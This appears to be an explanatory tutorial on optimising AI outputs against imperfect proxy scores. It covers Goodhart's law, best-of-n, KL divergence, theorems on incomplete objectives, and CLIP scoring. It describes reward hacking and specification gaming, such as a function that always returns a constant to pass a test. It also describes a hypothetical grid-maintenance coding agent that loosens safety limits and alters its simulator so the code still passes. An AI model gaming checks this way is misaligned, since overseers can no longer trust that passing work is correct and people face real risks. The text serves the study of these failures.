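# Optimising generated outputs against an imperfect statement of what the user wants

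## Generating an output by optimising a score

Many systems that produce images, text or code give each candidate output a score that estimates how well it matches what the user wanted. They then search for an output with a high score, or train the model until its outputs tend to score highly. For example, an image generator might adjust a picture until it scores well against a caption, and a coding assistant might rewrite a program until it passes a set of tests.

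A high-scoring output can still fail to be what the user wants, so it helps to distinguish four terms. *User intent* is whatever the user would count as a good output after seeing and understanding it, including requirements they never stated. The *specification* is what the procedure receives in place of that intent, such as a prompt or a test suite. The procedure computes a *proxy score* from the specification and then tries to raise that score. *True quality* is how well an output serves user intent. Researchers cannot measure true quality directly, so they estimate it by asking people or by running checks that were not used in the optimisation. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, asks that studies state what such a check measures and not treat it as an oracle.

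### From what the user wants to a number

Suppose a user asks a coding assistant for a Python function that removes duplicates from a list of customer numbers. The numbers are in the order the customers arrived, and the user wants to keep that order. They don't say so because it never occurs to them that a program might change it. Given [3, 1, 3, 2], they expect [3, 1, 2].

Two short programs look like answers. The expression `list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))` keeps the first copy of each number in the original order and returns [3, 1, 2]. The expression `sorted(set(numbers))` puts the numbers into a set, a collection without repeats, then sorts them in ascending order and returns [1, 2, 3]. A programmer could easily write the second. The Python documentation lists removing duplicates as a common use of sets, and also states that sets do not record the order of insertion. *Intent Formalization*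 (Lahiri, 2026) starts from almost the same request and identifies a third reading, in which every number that occurs more than once should be removed entirely, leaving [1, 2].

*Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal test for this situation. A request for code is ambiguous if it has two plausible interpretations that call for different outputs on at least one input. The list [3, 1, 3, 2] is such an input. In the paper's classification, the two readings of "duplicates" are a semantic ambiguity, since one phrase has two meanings. Not mentioning order is vagueness, because the request omits a detail that the program needs.

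In *When Optimization Meets Human Intent*, Yan and Cheng (2026) describe the steps between a user's request and the score used to optimise a diffusion model's output. Diffusion models are image generators that start from random noise and gradually remove it. Users first express what they want through signals such as text, ratings, choices between pictures or selected regions. The system turns those signals into attributes and constraints that a computer can represent. Developers then use these to build an objective that scores each output. If there are several objectives, such as realism and faithfulness to the prompt, developers also have to combine them. Yan and Cheng argue that each of these steps can lose part of what the user wanted.

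The same steps apply to the duplicate-removal request, and order can go missing at more than one of them:

- **Expression.** The user never writes that the order matters.
- **Representation.** Someone turns the request into a test: given [1, 1, 2, 3], the function must return [1, 2, 3]. Both programs pass, because this list is already in ascending order. The test would have lost the requirement even if the user had written it down.
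- **Scoring.** The procedure reduces each program's behaviour to the share of tests it passes, which is 1 for both programs. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes this step as lossy compression, a mapping that gives several different behaviours the same score.
- **Combination.** A developer adds a small bonus for short code. `sorted(set(numbers))` is the shorter expression, so the program that the user does not want now scores higher than the one they do.

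Combining several scores is also difficult because developers usually fix the weights in advance, while users change their minds. Yan and Cheng describe someone who at first wants a picture to follow the prompt closely but, after seeing several candidates, cares more about variety.

They call the accumulated mismatch the Human–Proxy Gap and distinguish it from ordinary prediction error. A model can predict its target perfectly and still lead to bad outputs if the target leaves out something the user cares about. More data of the same kind would make the predictions more accurate but would not add the missing requirement to the target.

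Losing information is not always harmful, though. Wahi points out that a single number can be enough if it ranks outputs correctly. A score that equals true quality plus a constant misstates the quality of every output but still picks the best one. Similarly, a user whose lists always arrive in ascending order will never be able to tell which of the two programs they received.

### Specifications and the scores they yield

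Four forms of specification account for most of what follows.

| Specification | Proxy score | In the duplicate-removal example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A model's measure of similarity between prompt and output, or a rating from a model acting as judge | How well the code appears to match the user's sentence |
| Reference example | Distance from the example, with the sign reversed | Closeness to a program that the user liked before |
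| Test suite | Share of tests passed | 1 if the function turns [1, 1, 2, 3] into [1, 2, 3], otherwise 0 |
| Human comparisons | Output of a reward model | Predicted preference of programmers who have compared pairs of programs |

A postcondition is stricter than a test because every output must satisfy it, including outputs for inputs that nobody thought to list. For instance, it might require that each number in the result appears exactly once and in the order of its first appearance. Lahiri judges specifications of this kind by soundness, which means not rejecting correct programs, and completeness, which means rejecting incorrect ones. The single test in the table is sound but far from complete.

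Formal notation doesn't guarantee completeness either. Lahiri describes a specification for finding the elements that two lists share. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but it required only that every element of the result occur in both lists and that the result contain no repeats. An empty result satisfies both conditions, whatever the lists contain. A tool can catch some gaps like this one, but only the user can confirm that a specification is right, because the intent exists nowhere else.

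Human comparisons need an extra step before they yield a score. People look at two outputs and choose one, and developers then train a *reward model*, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, describe as a language model fine-tuned to predict which of two options a person will prefer. The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also uses. If outputs a and b have scores S(a) and S(b), the probability that a person prefers a is

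P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(S(a) − S(b)))).

Two programs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring program's chance to about 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so the zero point is arbitrary. If the programmers who made the comparisons never tried the programs on an unordered list, their choices contain no information about order for the reward model to learn from.

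### Three ways to raise the score

The *base generator* is the model that produces outputs before any optimisation against the proxy score. The request is x, an output is y, and p₀(y | x) is the probability that the base generator produces y given x. The proxy score is S(x, y) and the true quality is Q(x, y).

The simplest method is selection, which draws several outputs from p₀, scores them and returns the best-scoring one. It does not change the generator and only requires computing S, so it works for both pictures and programs. Every output it returns comes from the base generator, though the generator may produce that output very rarely.

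Gradient search works on a single output. The procedure starts from a list of numbers z that the generator can turn into an output g(z), finds the direction in which a small change to z raises the score fastest, takes a step that way, and repeats:

z_new = z + η · ∇S(x, g(z)).

Here η is the step size and ∇S is the gradient, which points in the direction of steepest increase. The method suits images, whose pixels can change by tiny amounts, but not programs scored by a test suite, because a program either passes or fails and there is no gradient to follow. Yan and Cheng group gradient search and selection together as generation-level optimisation, because both leave the model's parameters fixed and change only the current output.

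Training, their model-level optimisation, changes the parameters themselves, so that high-scoring outputs become more probable for every later request. In reinforcement learning the model generates outputs, the procedure scores them, and an update makes the better ones more likely. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the base generator. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, write the general aim as maximising the average of S minus β times the KL divergence from p₀, a measure of distance that the next part defines. The exact solution is

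p(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x) · e^(S(x, y)/β).

The score counts more when the constant β is smaller. With β = 1, a one-point advantage multiplies an output's relative odds by about 2.7, and with β = 0.1, by about 22,000. Other training methods learn directly from pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, without a separate reward model. In both cases the model keeps the raters' preferences, so a user who wants something different has to work against what the model has already learned.

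Wahi treats revising a standing prompt as another way to optimise outputs. A developer, or an automatic procedure, rewrites the instructions that accompany every request and keeps the version that scores best. As in training, the change carries over to later requests, but the model's parameters stay the same.

### Best-of-n and distance from the base generator

*Best-of-n*, the standard form of selection, draws n outputs independently from the base generator and returns the one with the highest proxy score. With n = 1, this is the same as sampling from the base generator. A larger n optimises the score more strongly, and researchers want to measure the strength of that optimisation in a unit that does not depend on how the score is scaled.

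The usual choice is *KL divergence*, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p is the distribution of outputs after optimisation, then

KL(p ‖ p₀) = average, over outputs y drawn from p, of log [ p(y | x) / p₀(y | x) ].

The ratio in the brackets is how many times more probable the output has become. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed, and its unit is the *nat* when the logarithms are natural. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* shows that if a procedure keeps only outputs from some set, the divergence is minus the logarithm of that set's probability under the base generator. Keeping the top 1% therefore gives a divergence of log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

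For best-of-n there is a simple formula:

KL(best-of-n ‖ p₀) ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n.

We can derive the divergence of best-of-n sampling from the base generator by ranking all possible outputs by score and giving each a position u between 0 (worst) and 1 (best), scaled so that a single draw from the base generator is equally likely to land anywhere. All n draws land below u with probability uⁿ, so the best of them has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, compared with 1 for the base generator. The divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under this new density, which equals log n + (n − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

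For n = 1,000 this gives 6.908 − 0.999, or about 5.9 nats, the same divergence as keeping roughly the top 1 in 370 outputs. OpenAI notes that n has to rise to about 60,000 to reach 10 nats. Because sixty times as many samples add only about four nats, best-of-n suits small amounts of optimisation, and developers who want more usually turn to training.

OpenAI's post and Gao and colleagues both treated the formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. The derivation above assumes a continuous scale on which no single output has a noticeable share of the probability. In their counterexample, the generator has just two outputs, one good and one bad, each with probability one half. Best-of-n returns the bad one only if all n draws are bad. The good output's probability can at most double, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula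 grows without limit as n increases. They also show that if no output has a probability above δ, the formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 1,000 that is about two million times δ, which is negligible for a long text that the model would almost never write twice, but the formula can be badly off for a one-line function that the model writes half the time.

KL divergence also doesn't measure the direction in which a model changes. Gao and colleagues observe that changes unrelated to the score can produce a large divergence without affecting quality, and that a small, well-aimed change can alter a model's behaviour a great deal. They advise against using KL to compare how much different methods have optimised.

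### Goodhart's law, overoptimisation and reward hacking

Concern about optimising a proxy is older than machine learning. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that an observed statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. Keith Hoskin extended the point to accountability systems in 1996, and in 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it the wording that people now quote as *Goodhart's law*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..."

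This can happen to the user with the list of customers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the base generator writes the order-keeping program 60% of the time, the sorting program 30% of the time, and a broken program otherwise. The proxy score is the single test, and best-of-n breaks ties at random. With n = 10, the user almost never gets a broken program and gets the order-keeping program about 67% of the time. More samples will not improve on that, since both the order-keeping and sorting programs pass the test. If the score also includes the bonus for short code, best-of-10 returns the sorting program whenever it appears among the ten samples, which happens 97% of the time. The user's chance of getting what they wanted falls from the base generator's 60% to about 3%, while the average score goes up.

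*Overoptimisation* is the stage at which the proxy score still rises while true quality falls. In Wahi's formulation, the average of S increases and the average of Q decreases from one step of optimisation to the next. This stage begins with the second sample in the example, but in other settings true quality improves for a while first.

*Reward hacking* means scoring well by exploiting errors in the proxy score instead of doing what the user wanted. A function that ignores its input and always returns [1, 2, 3] passes the one test, and it is shorter than either real solution. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the title term for behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Overoptimisation and reward hacking often occur together, but Wahi notes that an exploit can be there from the start, or can raise the score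 without changing quality. The optimiser can exploit a flaw without representing it, just by keeping whatever scores highest.

Krakovna and colleagues also explain that a small error in a specification can matter more as optimisers improve, because a stronger algorithm can find an odd solution that a weaker one would miss. Suppose the base generator writes the constant function once in 10,000 attempts. With the test and the bonus for short code as the score, best-of-4 would return it about once in 2,500 requests, and best-of-60,000 more than 99% of the time.

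## What a request leaves out, and what optimisation does with the omission

The user who wanted their customer list kept in order never said so, and a single test could not make up for the omission. A request can also fall short of user intent in other ways. It may be ambiguous, or it may contain a word that changes the output in ways the user does not expect. Sometimes the user has no preference yet about something that will matter to them once they see the result.

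### Four gaps between request and intent

She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, distinguish ambiguity, which is a property of the wording, from underspecification, which also depends on context. A request is underspecified if the words and everything else available to the system still leave several courses of action open. Ambiguity does no harm when the context settles the meaning, but even an unambiguous request can leave a system without enough information to choose an action. The three researchers study agents, which are language models that can call tools such as a payment service. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to "handle" a payment request, and the agent pays it. The word is clear, but the agent could also have rejected the request or asked for confirmation.

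Other cases are harder to classify. MBPP, a collection of short Python problems used to test coding models, includes a task to find the maximum value in a list of mixed types, such as integers, decimals and strings. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, consistently looked for the largest number, whether integer or decimal. The benchmark's tests require the largest integer. Richter and Papadakis class the task as ambiguous, but we could equally say that its author left out which types to consider. On either view, changing "value" to "integer" fixes the task, whereas rewording can't fix "handle" until the user has decided what they want done.

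Missing information does little damage when the system's defaults happen to match what the user wants. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected twenty plausible requirements for each of three jobs: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. Each prompt stated ten of a job's requirements, and the researchers measured how often the outputs met both the stated and unstated ones. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% for requirements that apply under certain conditions. For example, a travel adviser needs to mention visas only for trips abroad, so a developer who tests the prompt on domestic trips won't notice that it leaves out this requirement.

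Stating every requirement does not reliably solve the problem. As Yang and colleagues added requirements to a prompt, accuracy on the stated ones fell by as much as 19%. Leaving requirements to the model's defaults is also risky, because the defaults change. When developers moved to a newer version of the same model, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025. The stronger ones guessed more of the unstated requirements, so current models probably guess even more.

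In the third gap, the request contains the right word, but the word has the wrong effect. In *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025) use *operational semantics* to mean the way a phrase changes a model's output. To measure it, they had a model write with the phrase in the prompt, then calculated how the internal representation of the prompt without the phrase would have to shift to make that text more probable. Two phrases that require nearly the same shift have similar operational semantics. They then asked people whether they would expect text written to fit one phrase to fit the other as well, and looked for pairs that the model treated as similar but people did not.

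One such pair was "enthusiastic" and "dishonest". Adding the word "enthusiastic" to a writing prompt made the text produced by Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, more dishonest 97% of the time. When asked for an enthusiastic article about the James Webb Space Telescope's latest findings, the model wrote that the telescope had found water vapour in the Martian atmosphere, a possible sign of life. Without the word, its article opened with a sober account of the telescope's launch and mission.

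GPT-4 made these comparisons, and it might mistake exuberance for dishonesty. Jones and colleagues checked it against three human annotators on 200 examples from their experiments. When all three annotators agreed, GPT-4 agreed with them 97% of the time. Since GPT-4 compares two texts, a word with no effect on honesty would score around 50%, so this pair's score of 97% is a large effect but not as large as it sounds. This pair is also one of the most striking from a method designed to find bad ones. For Llama 3 in this kind of writing task, the surprising pairs the method found averaged 79.7%, against 48.1% for pairs that people found surprising but that the researchers had not filtered by the model's behaviour. The researchers tested only two small models, both now old.

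It is unclear whether the model "understands" the word differently from the user. Enthusiastic prose on the internet may contain more exaggeration, and the model may reproduce both together. The user gets the same article either way. The danger grows if the proxy score comes from another model that judges how enthusiastic a text is. Jones and colleagues point out that such a judge might rate the dishonest version as more enthusiastic. Training on its scores would then reinforce the problem.

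The fourth gap occurs when the user has not yet formed the preference. For example, someone might ask for a picture of a cosy kitchen and discover, on seeing one, that they dislike yellow light. They could not have reliably answered a question about lighting before that. The customer list is a different case, because its owner had never thought about order but would have said at once that it mattered if asked, so the information was only missing from the request.

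Defining user intent as what the user would accept after seeing an output covers this person if there is a single answer to find, but there may not be. If they would have been happy with the yellow kitchen had they seen it after three gloomy ones, their verdict depends on the order of viewing, and no score computed in advance can match it. There is little direct evidence on this gap. Yang and colleagues describe developers who write a short prompt, notice outputs they dislike and add instructions, but this does not show whether the developers had forgotten a requirement or had only just acquired it.

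### When every sample makes the same mistake

When a description allows several programs, a user might hope that a model answering it ten times would write different ones, revealing the gap in the request. Some existing tools rely on such differences and ask the user a question only when the samples disagree.

Richter and Papadakis tested that assumption on 378 MBPP problems. They used three altered versions of each description, one ambiguous, one missing a requirement and one self-contradictory. They kept the intended program and its tests the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5's results follow.

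| Altered description | Pass rate, one sample | Drop from the original, in percentage points | Tasks on which all ten samples behaved alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 44.0% | 35.7 | 59.8% |
| Incomplete | 39.1% | 40.6 | 66.1% |
| Contradictory | 12.9% | 66.8 | 64.6% |

The drop of 66.8 points is the largest in the study for a single sample. No program can meet all the demands of a contradictory description, so a model can pass only by resolving the contradiction in a way that matches the hidden tests. The ambiguous and incomplete versions better represent ordinary requests. On two other benchmarks, HumanEval and LiveCodeBench, Claude's pass rate fell by only 5.0 and 2.3 points. Descriptions in those benchmarks include sample inputs with the correct outputs, and Richter and Papadakis think these samples partly make up for what the words leave out.

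Across the three models tested, all ten samples behaved alike on between 50.3% and 73.0% of the underspecified MBPP tasks. Several pass rates for Qwen3-32B are identical to those for GPT-4.1-mini, which looks like a copying error, but Claude's figures fall inside the same range. Agreement is fine when the samples follow the intended reading. But on 23% to 55% of the tasks, the samples were alike and wrong, compared with 10% to 11% for the original descriptions.

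Ten matching samples are also weaker evidence than they seem. If the model would write a different program with probability ε each time, the chance that ten samples all miss it is (1 − ε)¹⁰, which stays above 5% until ε reaches about 0.26. So with 95% confidence, ten identical answers rule out only alternatives that the model would produce more than a quarter of the time. Richter and Papadakis calculate that lowering this threshold below 1% takes about 300 samples per task.

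Generating more samples helps a user only if at least one of them is correct. With 25 attempts at each ambiguous description, Claude wrote at least one correct program for 52.1% of the tasks, compared with 85.2% with the original wording. Best-of-25 selection could therefore succeed on at most 52.1% of the ambiguous tasks, however good the scoring method. The researchers introduced the flaws into the descriptions deliberately, and real requests may contain them in different proportions.

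### What happens to the attributes that nobody scores

The models filled the gaps with their defaults, which were sometimes wrong, so these failures did not require optimisation. Optimising a score can also make things the request leaves out worse.

Economists have studied a similar problem in contracts, which rarely cover every circumstance. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compare AI designers to people who draft contracts, because both have to turn their goals into terms that someone or something else can carry out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, a paper first presented in 2020, prove a theorem about what follows when those terms are incomplete. It starts from four premises:

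1. The user values L different attributes of the result. True quality Q increases with each of them.
2. The proxy score S depends on only J of these attributes, where J is less than L. It increases with each of those.
3. All the attributes draw on limited resources. A function C, which increases with every attribute, must stay at or below zero, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another.
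4. The optimiser carries on until the proxy score reaches its highest possible value, or rises without limit if there is no such value.

Their illustration is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True quality is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers score only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. With invented starting values, the optimisation might go like this:

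| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first both columns on the right go up, because revenue and engagement start so low that raising them a little takes almost nothing from the other two attributes. The best possible result is 5 for every attribute. After that the score keeps rising while quality falls, and the designers end up worse off than if they had left the system alone.

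The last row illustrates the paper's first result. If the optimisation settles on a final state, every unscored attribute must be at its minimum. Otherwise the optimiser could still lower one of them a little to raise a scored attribute.

In this example the damage stops there, because no attribute can fall below zero. The main theorem covers cases where it continues. For any level of quality u, however low, optimisation will eventually take true quality down to u or below, whichever attributes the designer chose to score, if two conditions hold. First, the states that are both possible and at least as good as u must form a closed and bounded set, which roughly means that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. Second, at least one unscored attribute must be able to fall far enough.

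The proof uses the same trade as before. It starts from the state with the highest proxy score among all possible states with quality of at least u. Reducing an unscored attribute slightly and spending the freed resources on a scored one produces a state that scores higher than any state with quality of at least u. The new state must therefore have quality below u, and so must every other state with a score that high. An optimiser that keeps raising the score must eventually reach one of these states.

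*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the premise that the score leaves some attributes out altogether, which is an extreme kind of error. The paper reports that Sven Neth, in an otherwise favourable review, objected that the theorem does not cover proxies that include every attribute in simplified form. It therefore studies scores that include every attribute but weigh them differently from the user. Suppose the recommender's score counts all four attributes but gives revenue and engagement ten times the weight of diversity and well-being. The score is highest when revenue and engagement are each about 7.04 and diversity and well-being are each about 0.70. True quality is then 15.5, still below the starting point of 16.

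Cross and colleagues consider the states in which no attribute can improve without another getting worse. If the user would rate any of these states at η or lower, then there is a score that increases in every attribute but leads to quality of η or less when optimised. Their example is a restaurant agent whose score rewards both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but which sacrifices satisfaction completely. They prove that such scores exist, not how often a designer would write one, and they note that estimating this would require assumptions about which scores training tends to produce.

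Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is to forbid the optimiser from changing anything the score leaves out. A suitably chosen proxy score then rises only when true quality does. But in the recommender example, diversity and well-being, fixed at 7 each, use up 98 of the 100 units. Revenue and engagement are already as high as they can go, so the system does neither harm nor good. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also acknowledge that it is hard to protect a long list of attributes that nobody has written down.

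Their second remedy is to change the score regularly. At each step the designer scores the attributes that currently give the most extra quality for the resources they use. At the start these are revenue and engagement. When all four attributes reach 5, they give equal returns and the designer should stop. This works only if the optimiser wastes nothing, moves slowly enough for the designer to react, and leaves the designer able to intervene. If the optimiser might destroy resources for a negligible gain in score, the safest policy in the model is to switch it off immediately.

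Combining the remedies gives the best result. The designer scores the attribute with the highest return together with the one with the lowest, and freezes the others. Trading revenue against well-being this way brings both to 5, and trading engagement against diversity brings those two to 5 as well. The system reaches the optimum of 20, but only because somebody knew all four attributes and could compare their returns, which is the knowledge missing from the original score.

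### How much a designer would have to say

If a score is always incomplete, how complete does it have to be? *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) quantifies this for objectives that judge only outcomes, not the actions that led to them. In its model, a designer sends some information about what they want, which becomes a proxy score. The agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the plan with the highest expected score.

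They define a catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. The first is a plan chosen with no knowledge of the environment or of the designer's wishes. For example, a robot with an untrained control network falls over and lies on the floor, useless but harmless. The second is a highly capable agent that maximises a score unrelated to what the designer wants. It would rearrange the world very effectively for an arbitrary purpose, which they expect to be far worse. They set a safety threshold V† between the two baselines and call an average result below it catastrophic.

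To stay above the threshold, the proxy score must satisfy

information in the proxy score ≥ (1/p) · KL( V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2 ).

The left side is the mutual information between the proxy score and true quality, and the designer's message must contain at least that many bits. V̄ is the average quality from maximising an unrelated score, and σ̄ is its standard deviation. The KL term is the divergence between two biased coins that land heads with the probabilities shown. It grows as good outcomes become rarer, and roughly reflects the number of bits needed to specify one safe outcome.

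The other factor depends on what the agent can achieve. Each outcome has some probability that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face, and p is the largest of these probabilities. If p is small, naming one safe outcome does not help much, because the agent will probably be unable to achieve it. The designer then needs to list roughly 1/p alternatives.

A toy case in the paper illustrates the formula. Every outcome is either safe, with quality 1, or unsafe, with quality 0. The outcomes are divided at random into L = 1/p groups. Only one group will be attainable, and the designer does not know which. The agent will pick the highest-scoring outcome in that group, so the designer needs the highest-scoring outcome to be safe in a large enough share of the groups. Knowing about one group doesn't help with the next, so the designer needs separate information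 about each.

Suppose that one outcome in 1,000 is safe, the threshold is 0.5, and a plan chosen blindly is safe 90% of the time (the model requires this last figure to exceed the threshold). Each group requires about 4 bits, so the designer needs about 40 bits for ten groups and about 4 million for a million groups. Making safe outcomes a thousand times rarer raises the requirement to only about 9 bits per group, so attainability accounts for most of the total.

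Marklund and his co-authors apply this to a coding agent that maintains a company's software, treating the entire future record of prompts, data and logs as an outcome. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a designer might need to specify millions or billions. These figures are illustrative guesses. The formula gives terabytes only if safe records are almost unimaginably rare among all conceivable ones. If one record in a million were safe, about 20 bits would be enough to single out a safe one.

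The strongest premise is that the quality of each outcome is independent of the quality of every other, so the agent can't learn anything about one future from what the designer says about a similar one. Real preferences lack this independence. For example, the short instruction "Keep the first copy of each number, in the original order" is enough to sort an unlimited number of programs into right and wrong.

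A simple case shows how much the theorem depends on assuming independence. Suppose the record of an outcome includes whether the agent did anything. A designer could give the top score to every future in which it did nothing. That instruction takes very few bits, and the agent can always follow it. The result would be useless but, on average, no worse than the harmless baseline. The theorem does not cover this case because the futures in which the agent does nothing are better on average than the rest, which the independence assumption rules out.

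Marklund and colleagues recognise the problem and prove a second version of the bound for outcomes that fall into known clusters, where quality is the same throughout a cluster and independent between clusters. The bound keeps its form, but p becomes the chance of reaching at least one outcome in a cluster. They argue that p may hardly rise, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. The multiplier depends heavily on that claim. If a cluster contains 1,000 outcomes and each is attainable with probability 1 in 1,000, independently of the others, the agent can reach at least one of them 63% of the time, and the multiplier falls from 1,000 to about 1.6. If the outcomes are all attainable together or not at all, the multiplier stays at 1,000.

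Generalising well would reduce the number of bits, but it would not by itself make a score safe. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) contains a constructed example in which the proxy reward is correct everywhere except at one intermediate goal, where it gives a twentieth of the reward for the final goal. The agent can collect this smaller reward at every step by staying at the intermediate goal, whereas reaching the final goal commits it to a very long wait before it can earn anything else. This single error is enough to make the agent stay at the intermediate goal and never reach the final one.

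The second premise to question is that the designer specifies the objective once, before the agent learns about its environment. The list of alternatives has to be so long because the designer must plan for every environment in advance. A designer who could wait to see which options were available would only have to judge those. The paper states that fixing the objective in advance is not the best approach and describes continual learning of preferences as a promising alternative. It leaves open when such learning would prevent catastrophe.

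They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. It uses a penalised objective like the one for training with a KL penalty, in which the agent maximises

λ · (expected proxy score) − KL(P ‖ P₀).

Here P is the agent's distribution over plans, P₀ is uniform over the best uninformed plans, and λ corresponds to 1/β, so a larger λ means more optimisation pressure. However few bits the designer can send, some proxy score and some positive λ give better results than the uninformed plans, provided those plans sometimes differ in true quality.

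This is because, when λ is very small, the change in average quality is approximately λ times the covariance between the proxy score and true quality under P₀. A score that agrees with the designer only slightly more often than chance has a positive covariance, so a small enough λ improves average quality. A larger λ can concentrate the probability on plans where the score is wrong. The theorem gives neither the size of the gain nor a method for finding a good λ.

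### From acting in the world to producing one output

Both theorems are about agents that change the world. Producing a picture or a paragraph is a much smaller task, but some of the premises still apply. If a 200-word summary is optimised for the number of facts, the facts will crowd out the explanations that make them readable. This is the same problem the recommender has, except that the limited resource is words.

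In other cases, the stated and omitted requirements do not compete for a shared resource. A program can remove duplicates from a customer list just as well while keeping the list in order, so losing the order did not raise the score until the score included a bonus for short code.

The theorem about unscored attributes also describes a limit, so it doesn't show whether the best of 16 samples is already past the peak. A single output usually can't become arbitrarily bad, because a user who dislikes a picture can delete it. That protection depends on the user noticing the problem, so it doesn't help someone who publishes the enthusiastic telescope article without checking it.

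Marklund and colleagues' bound is much weaker when the text itself is the outcome. A model can write any text of reasonable length, so p is 1 and the designer needs no list of alternatives. In the toy case, the requirement drops from 4 million bits to 4. Their definition of catastrophe is also hard to apply to text. An uninformed plan for writing produces random characters, and maximising an unrelated score probably produces a different kind of gibberish. Both are worthless, so they differ too little in value to leave much room for a safety threshold between them.

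The theorem applies better when the outcome includes what happens after the text is written. The paper's hypothetical example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and is scored on the number of outages and on whether it passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits, which reduces the number of shutdowns, and then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. Each change is only text, and a reviewer could reject it. If nobody does, the score improves and the risk of a serious blackout goes up.

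## Measured similarity to the request

Some procedures measure how far each output is from the request itself and look for the closest one. Nobody has to turn the prompt into tests or ratings, so there seem to be fewer places to lose information. But a sentence can't be compared directly with a picture, so a model first has to convert both into the same form, and its mistakes become errors in the proxy score.

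### How CLIP compares text with images

The best-known model of this kind is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with text. CLIP consists of two neural networks. One converts an image into a list of numbers called an *embedding*, and the other converts a text into an embedding of the same length, which is 512 numbers in one widely used version. The similarity between an image embedding v and a text embedding c is the cosine of the angle between them:

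cos(v, c) = (v · c) / (‖v‖ · ‖c‖).

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists. Dividing by the lengths of the vectors makes the result depend only on their directions. The lists [3, 4] and [6, 8] point the same way and have a cosine of 1, while [3, 4] and [4, 3] have a cosine of 0.96. A cosine of 0 means the vectors are at right angles.

CLIP learned from batches of 32,768 pairs. For each image, the task was to pick out its own text from all the texts in the batch, and for each text, its own image. The probability that CLIP gives to text j for image i is

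P(text j | image i) = e^(cos(vᵢ, cⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ e^(cos(vᵢ, cₖ)/τ),

where the sum runs over every text in the batch. Training also sets the constant τ, but Radford and colleagues did not let 1/τ go above 100.

As with the Bradley–Terry scores described earlier, adding the same amount to every cosine leaves the probabilities unchanged. Training therefore teaches CLIP to give the right text a higher cosine than the wrong ones, but not to give it any particular value. Suppose 1/τ is 100, the right text has a cosine of 0.30 and the other 32,767 all have 0.10. The right text then gets more than 99.99% of the probability, so raising its cosine closer to 1 would barely reduce the loss.

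*Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (Freiberger, Kun and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in practice, the embeddings of a well-matched image and text have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3, which is an angle of about 73 degrees. Researchers call this persistent misalignment between text and image embeddings the *modality gap*. It leaves a lot of room for scores higher than those real images reach.

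The training also does little to teach CLIP how the parts of a sentence fit together. A batch will rarely contain two captions with the same words in a different order, so recognising the objects is usually enough to match an image to its caption. Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, searched for an image with a high score for "A big dog chasing a small kitten" and got a big kitten chasing a small dog. Paiss, Chefer and Wolf (2022), in *No Token Left Behind*, found that the score can depend on only some of the important words in a prompt. They describe an image editor that used CLIP to try to give a person purple hair, but changed the colour of the shirt and the background instead.

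Details that the prompt leaves open depend on CLIP's associations. When Kazemi and colleagues generated 100 images for "A successful student in university", a second CLIP model classified 98 of them as showing a man. Adding "female" to the prompt reversed the result, so CLIP could represent both men and women.

### Searching for the highest score

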